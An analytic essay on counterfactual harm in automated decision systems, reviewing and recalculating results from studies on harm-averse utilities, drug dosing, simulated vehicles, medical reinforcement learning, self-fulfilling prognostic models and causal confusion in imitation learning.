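The riskier gun has an average utility of 5/42, and the safer gun has half of 6/42, or 3/42. The riskier gun's average is therefore higher by 1/21, although it kills more people. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that such utilities violate the axioms of classical decision theory and could turn a person into a money pump, someone who pays for a series of trades that leaves them where they began.

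The example does apply to the remedy that Richens and colleagues propose, because halving the credit for the safer gun is equivalent to a harm aversion of 1 with the riskier gun as the default. But the riskier gun is a strange default. If the default is not to play, the harm of each gun is its chance of killing, and the safer gun is the better choice at any level of harm aversion.

The ranking also depends on the assumption of independence. The riskier gun ranks ahead only if more than 1/42 of people would survive it and die with the safer one. If everyone who survives the riskier gun would also survive the safer one, that share is zero and the safer gun ranks ahead. We could not determine which assumption is right from any record of deaths.

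The example shows that harm aversion can lead to more deaths when someone chooses a bad default, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. With the riskier gun as the default, neither gun is strictly harmful, because the riskier one has zero harm and the safer one has the higher survival rate.

### Consistent preferences over potential outcomes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms require, among other things, that preferences be transitive and that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. A person whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

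Koch and colleagues reply that whether these preferences are inconsistent depends on how the prizes are described. If the only prizes are life and death, preferring the riskier gun is inconsistent with preferring life. But a person might regard "alive, and would have died with the other gun" as a different prize from "alive, and would have lived either way". A counterfactual utility is an ordinary utility function over these more fully described prizes, and Koch and colleagues prove that its expected value satisfies the axioms. They also show that the same preferences can violate the axioms when described only in terms of outcomes that actually occur. In their terms, the tuberculosis cycle comes from a menu-dependent comparison, in which the available alternatives change from one choice to the next.

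This answers the charge of inconsistency, but almost any preference becomes consistent if we describe the prizes in enough detail. Koch and colleagues therefore also try to show that preferring the riskier gun can be sensible.

Another version of the roulette example replaces the guns with a judge who must either release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention before trial. Without bail, 5/6 of arrestees are not rearrested before trial, and with bail 6/7 are not. If the potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of arrestees and causes the rearrest of 12% who would not otherwise have been rearrested. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause such harm than to fail to prevent a crime might well release people, even though bail gives the lower rearrest rate. This conclusion no longer looks absurd, although the numbers and weights are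 the same as in the roulette example.

The 12% is an assumption, and the rearrest rates alone are compatible with any figure from 0 to 14%. A judge could reach the same decision without counterfactuals by treating bail as a burden on everyone who receives it. If preventing one rearrest is worth 1, a utility penalty of more than 1/42 for each use of bail favours release. Koch and colleagues make the same point about roulette, where a large enough penalty for using the safer gun would make an ordinary utility function favour the riskier one.

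There is firmer evidence that people care about the option they turned down. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility function for money alone fits both choices, but one that includes regret about the forgone option can. These results show how people choose, but a doctor or regulator may still think people should choose differently.

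Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest a different fix, which treats each person's potential outcomes as uncertain and averages over that uncertainty before applying the utility. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to do this. They also show that, under mild conditions, the resulting method leads to the same decisions as some ordinary utility, so the extra weight on harm disappears.

### Which counterfactual preferences data can serve

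Koch and Imai proved in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that a utility that refers to potential outcomes avoids the problem of unobservable pairs if and only if it is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome.

Additivity is simple to test when the outcomes are life and death. For a given action, add the scores for people who would live either way and people who would die either way, then subtract the scores for the two groups whose survival depends on the action. The utility is additive if the result is zero for every action. In the roulette example, the result for the riskier gun is 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, so the utility in that example is not additive. Counterfactual harm fails the test in the same way. The proof of Theorem 4 used the same combination of four numbers to determine whether re-pairing the outcomes changed the harm.

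An additive utility can still include some regret. Suppose a doctor scores 1 if the patient survives and loses r if the patient would have survived under the other treatment, whether or not the patient survives. The difference in expected score between the two treatments is (1 + r) times the difference in their survival rates, so for any positive r the doctor picks the treatment with the higher rate. Data can guide this doctor only because the penalty doesn't distinguish patients who would have survived under either treatment from those who would have survived only under the other one.

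There is little room for disagreement about the mathematics. Outcome data don't determine harm without further assumptions, counting the people harmed can produce a cycle, and the roulette sum comes to 1/21 in favour of the riskier gun. Even the disagreement about the axioms is mostly resolved once each side specifies which prizes it is ranking.

The remaining disagreements are mostly about values: what to use as the default, whether a death caused by treatment is worse than one caused by disease, and whether that difference still matters when nobody can ever find out which deaths the treatment caused. A statistician who thinks it doesn't matter in that case can accept the whole proof, apart from the slips already noted, and see nothing wrong with a system that is indifferent between the two drugs. Someone who thinks it does matter has to accept that the system cannot learn from outcome data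 which drug to choose.

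## Simulations of harmful and harm-averse policies

In a simulation, researchers write the equations that produce the outcomes, so they can calculate how much harm a policy does. They can rarely do this with real data. However, the reliability of the results depends on how accurately the equations describe the real setting.

### The best dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues apply their measure to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took the model from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who fitted it to five randomised trials in schizoaffective patients. The outcome y is the improvement in a patient's symptoms, measured on a scale of 30 items that each score from 1 to 7. If the daily dose is a milligrams,

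y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

Here f(a) is a spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at chosen doses. On average θ₁ is 0.937 and θ₂ is −1.156, so the first term adds almost a point of improvement per milligram, and the second subtracts more as the dose rises. The average improvement is largest at 19.3 mg, where the two terms are 18.1 and −7.7 and sum to 10.4 points.

In the model, θ₁ and θ₂ are random, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10. A patient with low enough values would do worse with the drug than without it. Richens and colleagues take a dose of zero as the default and count each point of improvement as one unit of utility. They assume that ε has the same value for a patient at every dose, so it cancels out when they calculate harm.

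Their Theorem 5 gives the expected harm when outcomes are normally distributed and a single noise value determines how a person would do under every action. Let ΔU be the gain in expected utility over the default, and Δσ the difference between the standard deviations under the action and under the default. With z = ΔU/|Δσ|,

E[h] = |Δσ| n(z) − ΔU N(−z)

where n is the standard normal density and N(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. At 19.3 mg, ΔU is 10.4 and Δσ is 3.95, which gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Richens and colleagues print only relative changes in harm, so the absolute figures in the next table come from putting their parameters into the formula.

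| Daily dose | Average improvement (points) | Expected harm (points) | Patients per 1,000 who do worse than on no drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0052 | 4.2 |
| 18.3 mg | 10.38 | 0.0026 | 2.4 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 1.2 |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 0.6 |

The table agrees with the paper's two main results. With a harm aversion of 100, the dose that maximises harm-penalised utility falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose to about 16.3 mg removes 90% of the harm but only 2% of the improvement.

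The second result is less impressive when measured in points. The lower dose reduces harm by about 0.005 points, but it also reduces average improvement by 0.21 points, which is 44 times as much. Only someone with a harm aversion above 44 would prefer 16.3 mg to 19.3 mg.

Richens and colleagues conclude that ignoring harm will often lead to extreme harm values, but the dose model supports a weaker conclusion. Near the peak of the curve, average improvement hardly changes with the dose, while harm falls quickly in percentage terms because it comes from rare patients in the tail of a normal distribution. Harm there is already very small, so even a tenfold fall is a very small absolute change.

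They also defend a large harm aversion by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. But by their own formula, the 19.3 mg dose already gives about 2,000 points of benefit for each point of harm. The best dose is also less sensitive to harm aversion than they suggest, since a harm aversion of 10 lowers it only to about 18.8 mg.

It is also doubtful that these figures describe harm to patients. *Antipsychotics for negative and positive symptoms of schizophrenia*, which uses Crippa and Orsini's method, explains that researchers fit a curve to each trial and then combine the curves with a random-effects model, which allows for differences between trials. If so, the variances of θ₁ and θ₂ would measure how much the trials differ, or how uncertain the combined curve is. Richens and colleagues use them as if each patient had their own θ₁ and θ₂.

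If the effect of 19.3 mg varied between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3.95, the average improvement would still be 10.4 points, but the expected harm would be 0.77 points, about 150 times as high. We can't tell from the trials which standard deviation is right.

### A shift that can be read in two ways

Richens and colleagues also use the dose model to show how a reasonable, risk-averse objective can become harmful after a shift. The objective is a dose's average improvement minus β times the variance of the outcome, where β is positive. In the original model, the variance rises with the dose, so maximizing this objective gives doses below 19.3 mg, which also do less harm.

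The shift adds a term to the equation:

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε + η(10 − 0.5a)

The new noise variable η has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Untreated patients now vary much more, with a standard deviation of 10 points from this term alone. The drug reduces this variation and eliminates it at 20 mg. Because η averages zero, the average improvement at each dose stays the same, and 19.3 mg is still the best dose on average.

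The variance is now lowest at about 16.7 mg. A risk-averse system therefore picks a dose between 16.7 and 19.3 mg, and a larger β brings it closer to 16.7. Richens and colleagues state that, for every positive β, the chosen dose gives less average improvement and does more harm than 19.3 mg. If so, the risk-averse objective is strictly harmful after the shift.

They are right about the improvement, which is 10.25 points at 16.7 mg and 10.40 points at 19.3 mg. Whether they are right about the harm depends on how η relates to the random parts of θ₁ and θ₂. In the equation as written, these are separate variables, so the random variation in a patient's untreated outcome is unrelated to how well the drug works for them. If all the noise is instead merged into one variable, the patients who would do best untreated also do best at every dose. A recalculation from the published parameters supports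 the claim about harm in one of these cases and contradicts it in the other.

| Dose | Harm, separate noise | Share worse off, separate noise | Harm, merged noise | Share worse off, merged noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 mg | 0.56 | 13% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 19.3 mg | 0.87 | 16% | 0.10 | 4% |

With separate noise, the lower dose does less harm, contrary to the paper's claim. The claim holds only with merged noise. (The calculation leaves out ε, whose variance the paper does not give. If ε stays separate it cancels, and if it joins the merged noise the order of the two doses stays the same.)

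A patient who would improve by 20 points untreated is two standard deviations above the average. With separate noise and a typical response to the drug, this patient would improve by 13.5 points on 16.7 mg and by 11.1 on 19.3 mg. The higher dose harms them more because it removes more of the advantage they would have had untreated. With merged noise, the same patient is also two standard deviations above average on the drug, and would improve by 17.5 points on 16.7 mg and by 18.3 on 19.3 mg, so the higher dose harms them less.

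Theorem 5 allows only one noise variable, so anyone who applies it to the shifted equation must first merge the noise terms into one. This may be how Richens and colleagues arrived at their claim. Merging caused no problem in the original model, because a patient who takes no drug has no drug response that could vary. After the shift, merging changes which patients the drug harms.

No trial could distinguish the two cases, because the outcomes at every dose have the same normal distribution in both. A risk-averse system would therefore choose the same dose in both cases, but would be strictly harmful in only one. The example illustrates the theorem's central point quite well, though not in the way intended. Adding noise that shrinks with the dose isn't enough to make the objective harmful, because harm also depends on how each patient's outcomes at different doses are related.

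Even with merged noise, the needless harm is small. The most cautious dose causes 0.04 points more harm than 19.3 mg and gives 0.15 points less improvement. With separate noise, anyone with a harm aversion above about 0.5 would prefer the cautious dose.

### An investment assistant that needs no shift

The earlier example of Alice's $80 investment compares three assistants in a single environment. The table shows the points at which their choices change, based on the formulas in the paper's appendix.

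| What the assistant maximises | Weight on the penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | none | multiplies by 20 |
| Expected return minus a variance penalty | below 0.00025 | multiplies by 20 |
| | 0.00025 to 0.0031 | multiplies by less as the weight rises, down to 1.6 |
| | above 0.0031 | cancels |
| Expected return minus a harm penalty | below 11.9 | multiplies by 20 |
| | above 11.9 | makes the $10 trade |

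If the assistant does nothing, Alice has a 58% chance of earning more than the $80 she gets back by cancelling, so cancelling can harm her even though it looks cautious. By Theorem 5, its expected harm is about $51. Cancelling is strictly harmful because the $10 trade has a higher expected return and no harm. The variance penalty therefore fails before any distribution shift, and the example is not evidence about what happens after one.

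The harm is also much easier to calculate here than in medicine. Multiplying the investment doesn't change how the market moves, so anyone can later work out what Alice's original investment would have earned. A score that used this figure could penalise harm without guesswork about the causal model.

### Vehicles that can replay what happened

Software can make a similar comparison for a vehicle if it controls the vehicle's entire environment, as it does in a simulation. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train two kinds of simulated vehicle. A small rover had to get round a U-shaped corridor on a surface with uncertain grip, and a tractor-trailer had to park among obstacles.

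Engineers often train such systems by penalising collisions and raising the penalty until the collisions stop. This works badly if some collisions are unavoidable. A vehicle that starts moving fast towards a nearby wall will hit it whatever it does, so the penalty keeps rising and training becomes unstable. Limiting training to safe starting positions avoids the problem, but the vehicle may then never learn to handle dangerous ones.

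Vaskov and colleagues instead penalise only the violations that the vehicle causes. Under the default policy, both vehicles brake as hard as possible. The rover also steers towards the middle of the corridor, and the tractor-trailer holds its wheels steady. The program replays the next few steps from each point the vehicle reaches, using the default policy and the same random noise, such as the same changes in grip, and then estimates what would have happened after them. Harm is the amount by which the vehicle's worst violation exceeds its worst violation under the default policy. For the tractor-trailer, the size of a violation also depends on the speed of impact.

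They compared this with a constraint based on a treatment effect, which averages over the noise before comparing the vehicle with the default. A vehicle can crash in some conditions where braking would have been safe and still satisfy that constraint, if it avoids enough crashes in others. They tested two versions of each constraint, one limiting the size of the violations and the other limiting their probability. The test used 20,000 random starting states, including many from which braking would not have prevented a violation.

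| Training method | Rover: harm | Rover: reaches goal safely | Tractor-trailer: harm | Tractor-trailer: reaches goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm, size | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Counterfactual harm, probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |
| Treatment effect, size | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Treatment effect, probability | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| Two methods that match the default on average over all starts | 4–6% | 96–97% | 19–23% | 79–92% |
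| Four methods trained from safer starts | 5–10% | 92–96% | 16–20% | 89–91% |

The harm columns show the share of runs in which the vehicle did worse than the default would have done. The success columns cover only starts from which the default would have stayed safe.

A counterfactual constraint led to the least harm in both tasks, but the best version of the constraint differed between them. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the tractor-trailer could often avoid all harm only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, which a policy that picks its actions partly at random rarely does. Limiting the probability of harm therefore gave the policy little to learn from.

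The methods in the last row trained vehicles only from standing starts in safer positions but tested them from moving starts, so unfamiliarity may explain part of their higher harm. The treatment-effect constraints are a fairer comparison for the counterfactual versions because both used the same wide range of starts. Compared with these constraints, the best counterfactual version modestly reduced harm, from 3% to 2% for the rover and from 14% to 11% for the tractor-trailer.

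Grip and other conditions varied from run to run, but testing used the same simulator as training. Vaskov and colleagues did not change how actions lead to outcomes and then retrain the vehicles, so the study doesn't test Theorem 4. The learning program also had the equations of the environment and the value of every noise variable, which are what the theorem assumes a factual learner lacks. The replays added only 5% to the rover's training time and 25% to the tractor-trailer's.

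On a real road, engineers would have to estimate the noise from what the vehicle recorded. Vaskov and colleagues call this an active area of research. One option they mention is a number that sets how often a replay keeps the noise from the original run instead of drawing new noise. Choosing that number amounts to deciding how similar the imagined run would have been to the real one.

### Medical records with an assumed correlation

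Medical researchers usually have records instead of a simulator, so they can't replay events. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes a correlation between a person's outcomes under two actions, as explained earlier. Its method uses this correlation to estimate the harm rate, which here means the share of similar people who would have done better under a chosen reference action. The method subtracts a multiple of that rate from each recorded outcome, and an ordinary learning algorithm then maximises the adjusted outcomes.

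In a small example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average half of the patients do worse than they would on medication. Having surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and this harm rate to a quarter.

The paper then simulates 1,000 people over 20 steps and repeats this 100 times. With both a linear and a non-linear model, the harm-averse policy had the lowest average harm and the second-highest outcomes of the four policies tested. In the linear model, though, treatment changes a person's immediate outcome by −0.6 times a recorded trait X, and the noise is the same with and without treatment. X therefore determines whether treatment will hurt that person at that step. A policy that ignores harm may still treat people who will be hurt, because treatment raises X and a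 higher X improves later outcomes. The simulation thus tests a trade-off between present and future outcomes, not harm that can't be identified from the records.

The paper also applies the method to 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over five years. The next table gives the results when the assumed correlation is zero.

| Policy | Average outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
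| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Random treatment | 3.36 | 34% |
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.06 | 27% |
| Learned, harm penalty of 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Learned, harm penalty of 5 | 5.11 | 8% |
| Learned, harm penalty of 7 | 5.10 | 7% |

The paper emphasises that harm can be reduced by about 70% with a comparable overall outcome. A penalty of 5 achieves that reduction, but the outcome falls by 16%, which is substantial. The policy that ignored harm had a lower estimated harm rate than the treatments in the records, and much better outcomes. An ordinary objective can therefore reduce harm too, though it does not protect against every shift.

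The paper estimates the harm rates in the table rather than observing them, using the same kind of formula that the learning method penalises. The rates therefore show that the method lowers its own estimate of harm, not that fewer people would be worse off. The formula also makes the harm rate depend on the assumed correlation, yet the paper reports the same rates at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three policies without a penalty. It presumably evaluated these policies at one fixed correlation, in which case their figures don't show how much estimated harm depends on the correlation.

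The agent's causal knowledge here consists of that assumed correlation, a formula for the joint distribution, and the assumption that no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome. The paper reports no change to the environment after training. A shift that changed only how the outcomes are paired, like the last step of the proof, would not change the program's estimates of harm.

### Capping the share who might be harmed

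A more cautious method limits the largest harm that the data allow. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning Under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, train a policy to maximise welfare while keeping an upper bound on the share of people harmed below a chosen limit. They try two bounds. With s₀ as the success rate without treatment and s₁ as the rate with it, among people with the same recorded traits, the bounds are

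wide bound = min{s₀, 1 − s₁}

narrow bound = s₀(1 − s₁)

The wide bound is the same upper limit that trial data give. The narrow bound requires the extra assumption that, among people with the same traits, those who would do well untreated are at least as likely as others to do well with treatment. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable in medicine because a patient's general health affects both outcomes.

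The two hospitals from earlier show how this assumption can fail. Their survival rates give a wide bound of 0.2 and a narrow bound of 0.1. The narrow bound equals the harm of treatment 2 at the first hospital, but treatment 1 has a harm of 0.2 at the second. A policy that satisfied the narrow limit at both hospitals could therefore exceed the permitted harm at the second.

To test their method, Li and colleagues took people's traits from two existing datasets, IHDP, which concerns home visits to infants, and JOBS, which concerns job training. They used these traits to generate both potential outcomes for each person. Treatment would have harmed 65 of the 672 people in IHDP and 252 of the 2,570 in JOBS. They allowed the policy to harm at most a fifth of these people, or 13 in IHDP and 50 in JOBS.

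The next table gives their results for treatment without cost. The last column is a simple benchmark calculated from those results. It assumes that the policy with no limit is changed to withhold treatment at random until it harms as few people as the limited policy does.

| Dataset and policy | Welfare gain | People harmed | Welfare gain with random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, no limit | 158 | 19.1 | |
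| IHDP, narrow bound | 84 | 10.3 | 85 |
| IHDP, wide bound | 49 | 6.0 | 49 |
| JOBS, no limit | 584 | 113.7 | |
| JOBS, narrow bound | 237 | 43.2 | 222 |
| JOBS, wide bound | 114 | 16.8 | 86 |

Both bounds kept the average harm below the limit. But in IHDP the method did no better than random withholding, so it reduced harm by treating fewer people, not by finding those at risk. It did somewhat better in JOBS. The simulation favoured the narrow bound because it generated each person's two outcomes independently given their traits, which makes the narrow bound equal to the true harm.

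Li and colleagues also tried an objective that an advertising company might use, which counts only successes among the people treated. This objective doesn't account for people who would have succeeded anyway, so the resulting policy treated nearly everyone and harmed 64 of the 65 people at risk in IHDP and 251 of the 252 in JOBS. An ordinary treatment-effect objective lowered these numbers to 19 and 114, even without a counterfactual limit. With the advertising objective, the counterfactual limits worked much better than randomly withholding treatment. In IHDP, for example, the narrow bound gave a welfare gain of 44, while random withholding would have given 21.

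In JOBS, the policy meant to maximise welfare raised it by only 584, while the advertising policy, which treated almost everyone, raised it by 758. This suggests that the learning algorithm failed to find the welfare-maximising policy, so comparing its result with the harm-limited policies probably understates how much the limits reduce welfare.

The population did not shift after the policies were trained. The program used the causal knowledge that no hidden factor influenced both treatment and outcome. With the narrow bound, it also relied on the assumption about how outcomes are related.

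### When the system narrows a person's choices

Systems that advise people can cause harm that is easier to detect. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that help people classify things, such as images. The system offers a short list of possible labels, called a prediction set, and the person must choose from it. These lists make people more accurate on average, but they harm a person who would have answered correctly alone and answers incorrectly with the system.

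By default, people decide for themselves, and researchers can record how they do. If someone answered correctly without the system, but the system's list leaves out the right answer, that person would certainly have failed with the system. Researchers therefore know both outcomes in these cases, although only one happened. They need a further assumption only when the list includes the right answer, since the list might still lead a person to a wrong one.

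Straitouri and colleagues use conformal risk control to keep harm below a frequency that the user specifies. This method adjusts a system on past cases to keep its expected error rate on new ones below a chosen limit. Using predictions from two studies of human participants, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so the lists that help people most on average are not the ones that harm the fewest. The abstract doesn't describe a test after a distribution shift, and the standard guarantee for conformal risk control requires new cases to resemble the ones used to adjust the system.

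## Harm from models trained on records alone

A model trained only on observational data can also do harm for a simpler reason than the one behind the theorem. It may mistake a correlation in the records for the effect of an action, and when people act on its predictions, they change the process that produced the correlation. The earlier hypertension example involves the same mistake. A randomised trial would correct it, but not the failure shown by the theorem.

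### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One program learned simple rules, including that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

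The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma also tended to seek care sooner, according to slides by Caruana (2017). A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients' death rate low.

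Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern and judged them too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error but had no way to check the networks for others like it. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see and change its weight on asthma.

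Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, to train a more accurate model that people can still read term by term. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. It found the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. Testing the model's accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Removing asthma from the model would probably have lowered its AUC slightly.

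Learning the pattern is "not necessarily right or wrong", according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on these models. A hospital that wants to forecast deaths under its usual care should keep the pattern. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know how many asthma patients would die if sent home, and its records can't show this if it almost never sends them home.

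A trial that sent asthma patients home at random would show how they fare without hospital care, but ethics boards would be unlikely to approve one. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to get cleaner data is usually unethical. In this case, medical knowledge had to replace the trial.

### Accurate predictions that make themselves true

If a hospital had used the asthma rule, the model's accuracy would probably have fallen, because patients it ranked as low-risk would have died at home. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can also harm patients without becoming less accurate.

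In a hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It uses its records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. It then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, assuming that the side effects are worthwhile for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the people it would help.

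Suppose the centre has 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours (of 500) | 350 | 350 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours (of 500) | 200 | 100 |
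| Share of survivors who had the better prediction | 350/550 = 64% | 350/450 = 78% |
| Share of deaths that had the worse prediction | 300/450 = 67% | 400/550 = 73% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The preprint *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that when a model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the percentage of survivors and the percentage of deaths it predicts correctly. A hundred more patients die within six months, yet the model passes its accuracy check with a better score than before. This happens because AUC measures how well the model separates patients who survive from those who die, and withdrawing the treatment increased that separation.

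The general result covers a model that uses one binary feature to predict a binary outcome. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group's average outcome gets worse, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises.

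They prove that a model used this way is always self-fulfilling if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and never self-fulfilling if the treatment makes it less likely in both. The model is harmful if using it takes an effective treatment away from a group or gives a group a damaging one. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was before deployment, so a model that scores well on past records can still do harm.

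Only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUC, together with two other facts, determines whether the model did harm.

| Predicted outcome | Treatment before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Good, such as survival | no one | benefit | harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | no one | harm | benefit |

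The last row includes a common use of such models, giving a preventive drug to high-risk patients. Suppose 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients have heart attacks, the groups are equal in size, and the drug halves the rate in the high-risk group. The drug prevents 75 heart attacks in every 1,000 patients across both groups, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, so a hospital that withdrew models whose accuracy dropped would withdraw this one.

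The set-up is simple, whereas real doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and most models use many features. In a numerical experiment with the same set-up, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment effects were moderate, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

Another standard check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it made no difference to outcomes, because for each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect.

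In the cancer example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. A calibration check would detect this gap, but it would also flag a model that had raised survival. Staff would have to check whether survival was higher or lower than predicted, and even then another change at the same time might explain the difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They add that monitoring plans from the US and European medicines regulators seem to focus on predictive performance.

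The paper defines harm as a worse average outcome for a group, which a trial can measure. Counterfactual harm is still only partly identified, meaning that the data narrow it to a range. If radiotherapy is the default action, the survival rates in the cancer example show that withholding it harms at least 100 of the 500 patients with fast-growing tumours. The number could be as high as 200, because radiotherapy might kill some patients who would live without it.

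### When the records include the model's own results

The problem can get worse if engineers retrain a model on outcomes that it influenced. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital excludes anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which might rule out patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of them would then die, which would seem to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the records wouldn't show it, because none of them would be receiving it.

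*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests using cases in which doctors treated a patient despite a predicted poor outcome. These cases show what happens when such patients are treated, but doctors probably override a model for patients they expect to do well, so the survival rate in these cases could overstate other patients' chances.

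These works explain how harm could happen, but none measures counterfactual harm from a model in use. The pneumonia networks never reached patients, the ECMO case is hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulated data.

### Imitators that copy the wrong cause

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking very well from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. On the road, the network brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only if the network brakes. The same network drives well if engineers hide the dashboard, even though it then has less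 information.

The usual accuracy tests can miss this completely. Suppose a driver brakes once every 1,000 video frames, for 50 frames each time. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver in 998 of those 1,000 frames but never starts to brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the system's observations. In Pong, the system with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but earned lower rewards when it played.

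In a driving simulation by Dequan Wang and colleagues, a policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than a policy without them. But it drove only about half as far and averaged 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. It also averaged more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

To solve the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They ran it with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. In two of the control tasks, a few tens of runs were enough to find the inputs the expert actually used. Those runs are experiments, so they supply the interventional data that the recordings lack.

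Later researchers found remedies for particular cases that require less experimentation. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that copy the previous action. Its method needs no experiments because the researchers assume which correlation is misleading. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary only the system's starting state and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the policy.

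*BPP* (2026) reports that giving robots a history of observations still often hurts their performance, and that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion usually appeared with a particular background colour, so the policy could rely on the colour instead of the books. A method that found the demonstrations responsible for failures and rebalanced the data reached an 84% success rate.

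### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A related mistake can occur when a model learns to predict sequences of actions and results, then generates the actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In the recordings, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize, so a model trained on them learns that a prize follows every choice. When the model chooses a box without knowing where the prize is, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is one half.

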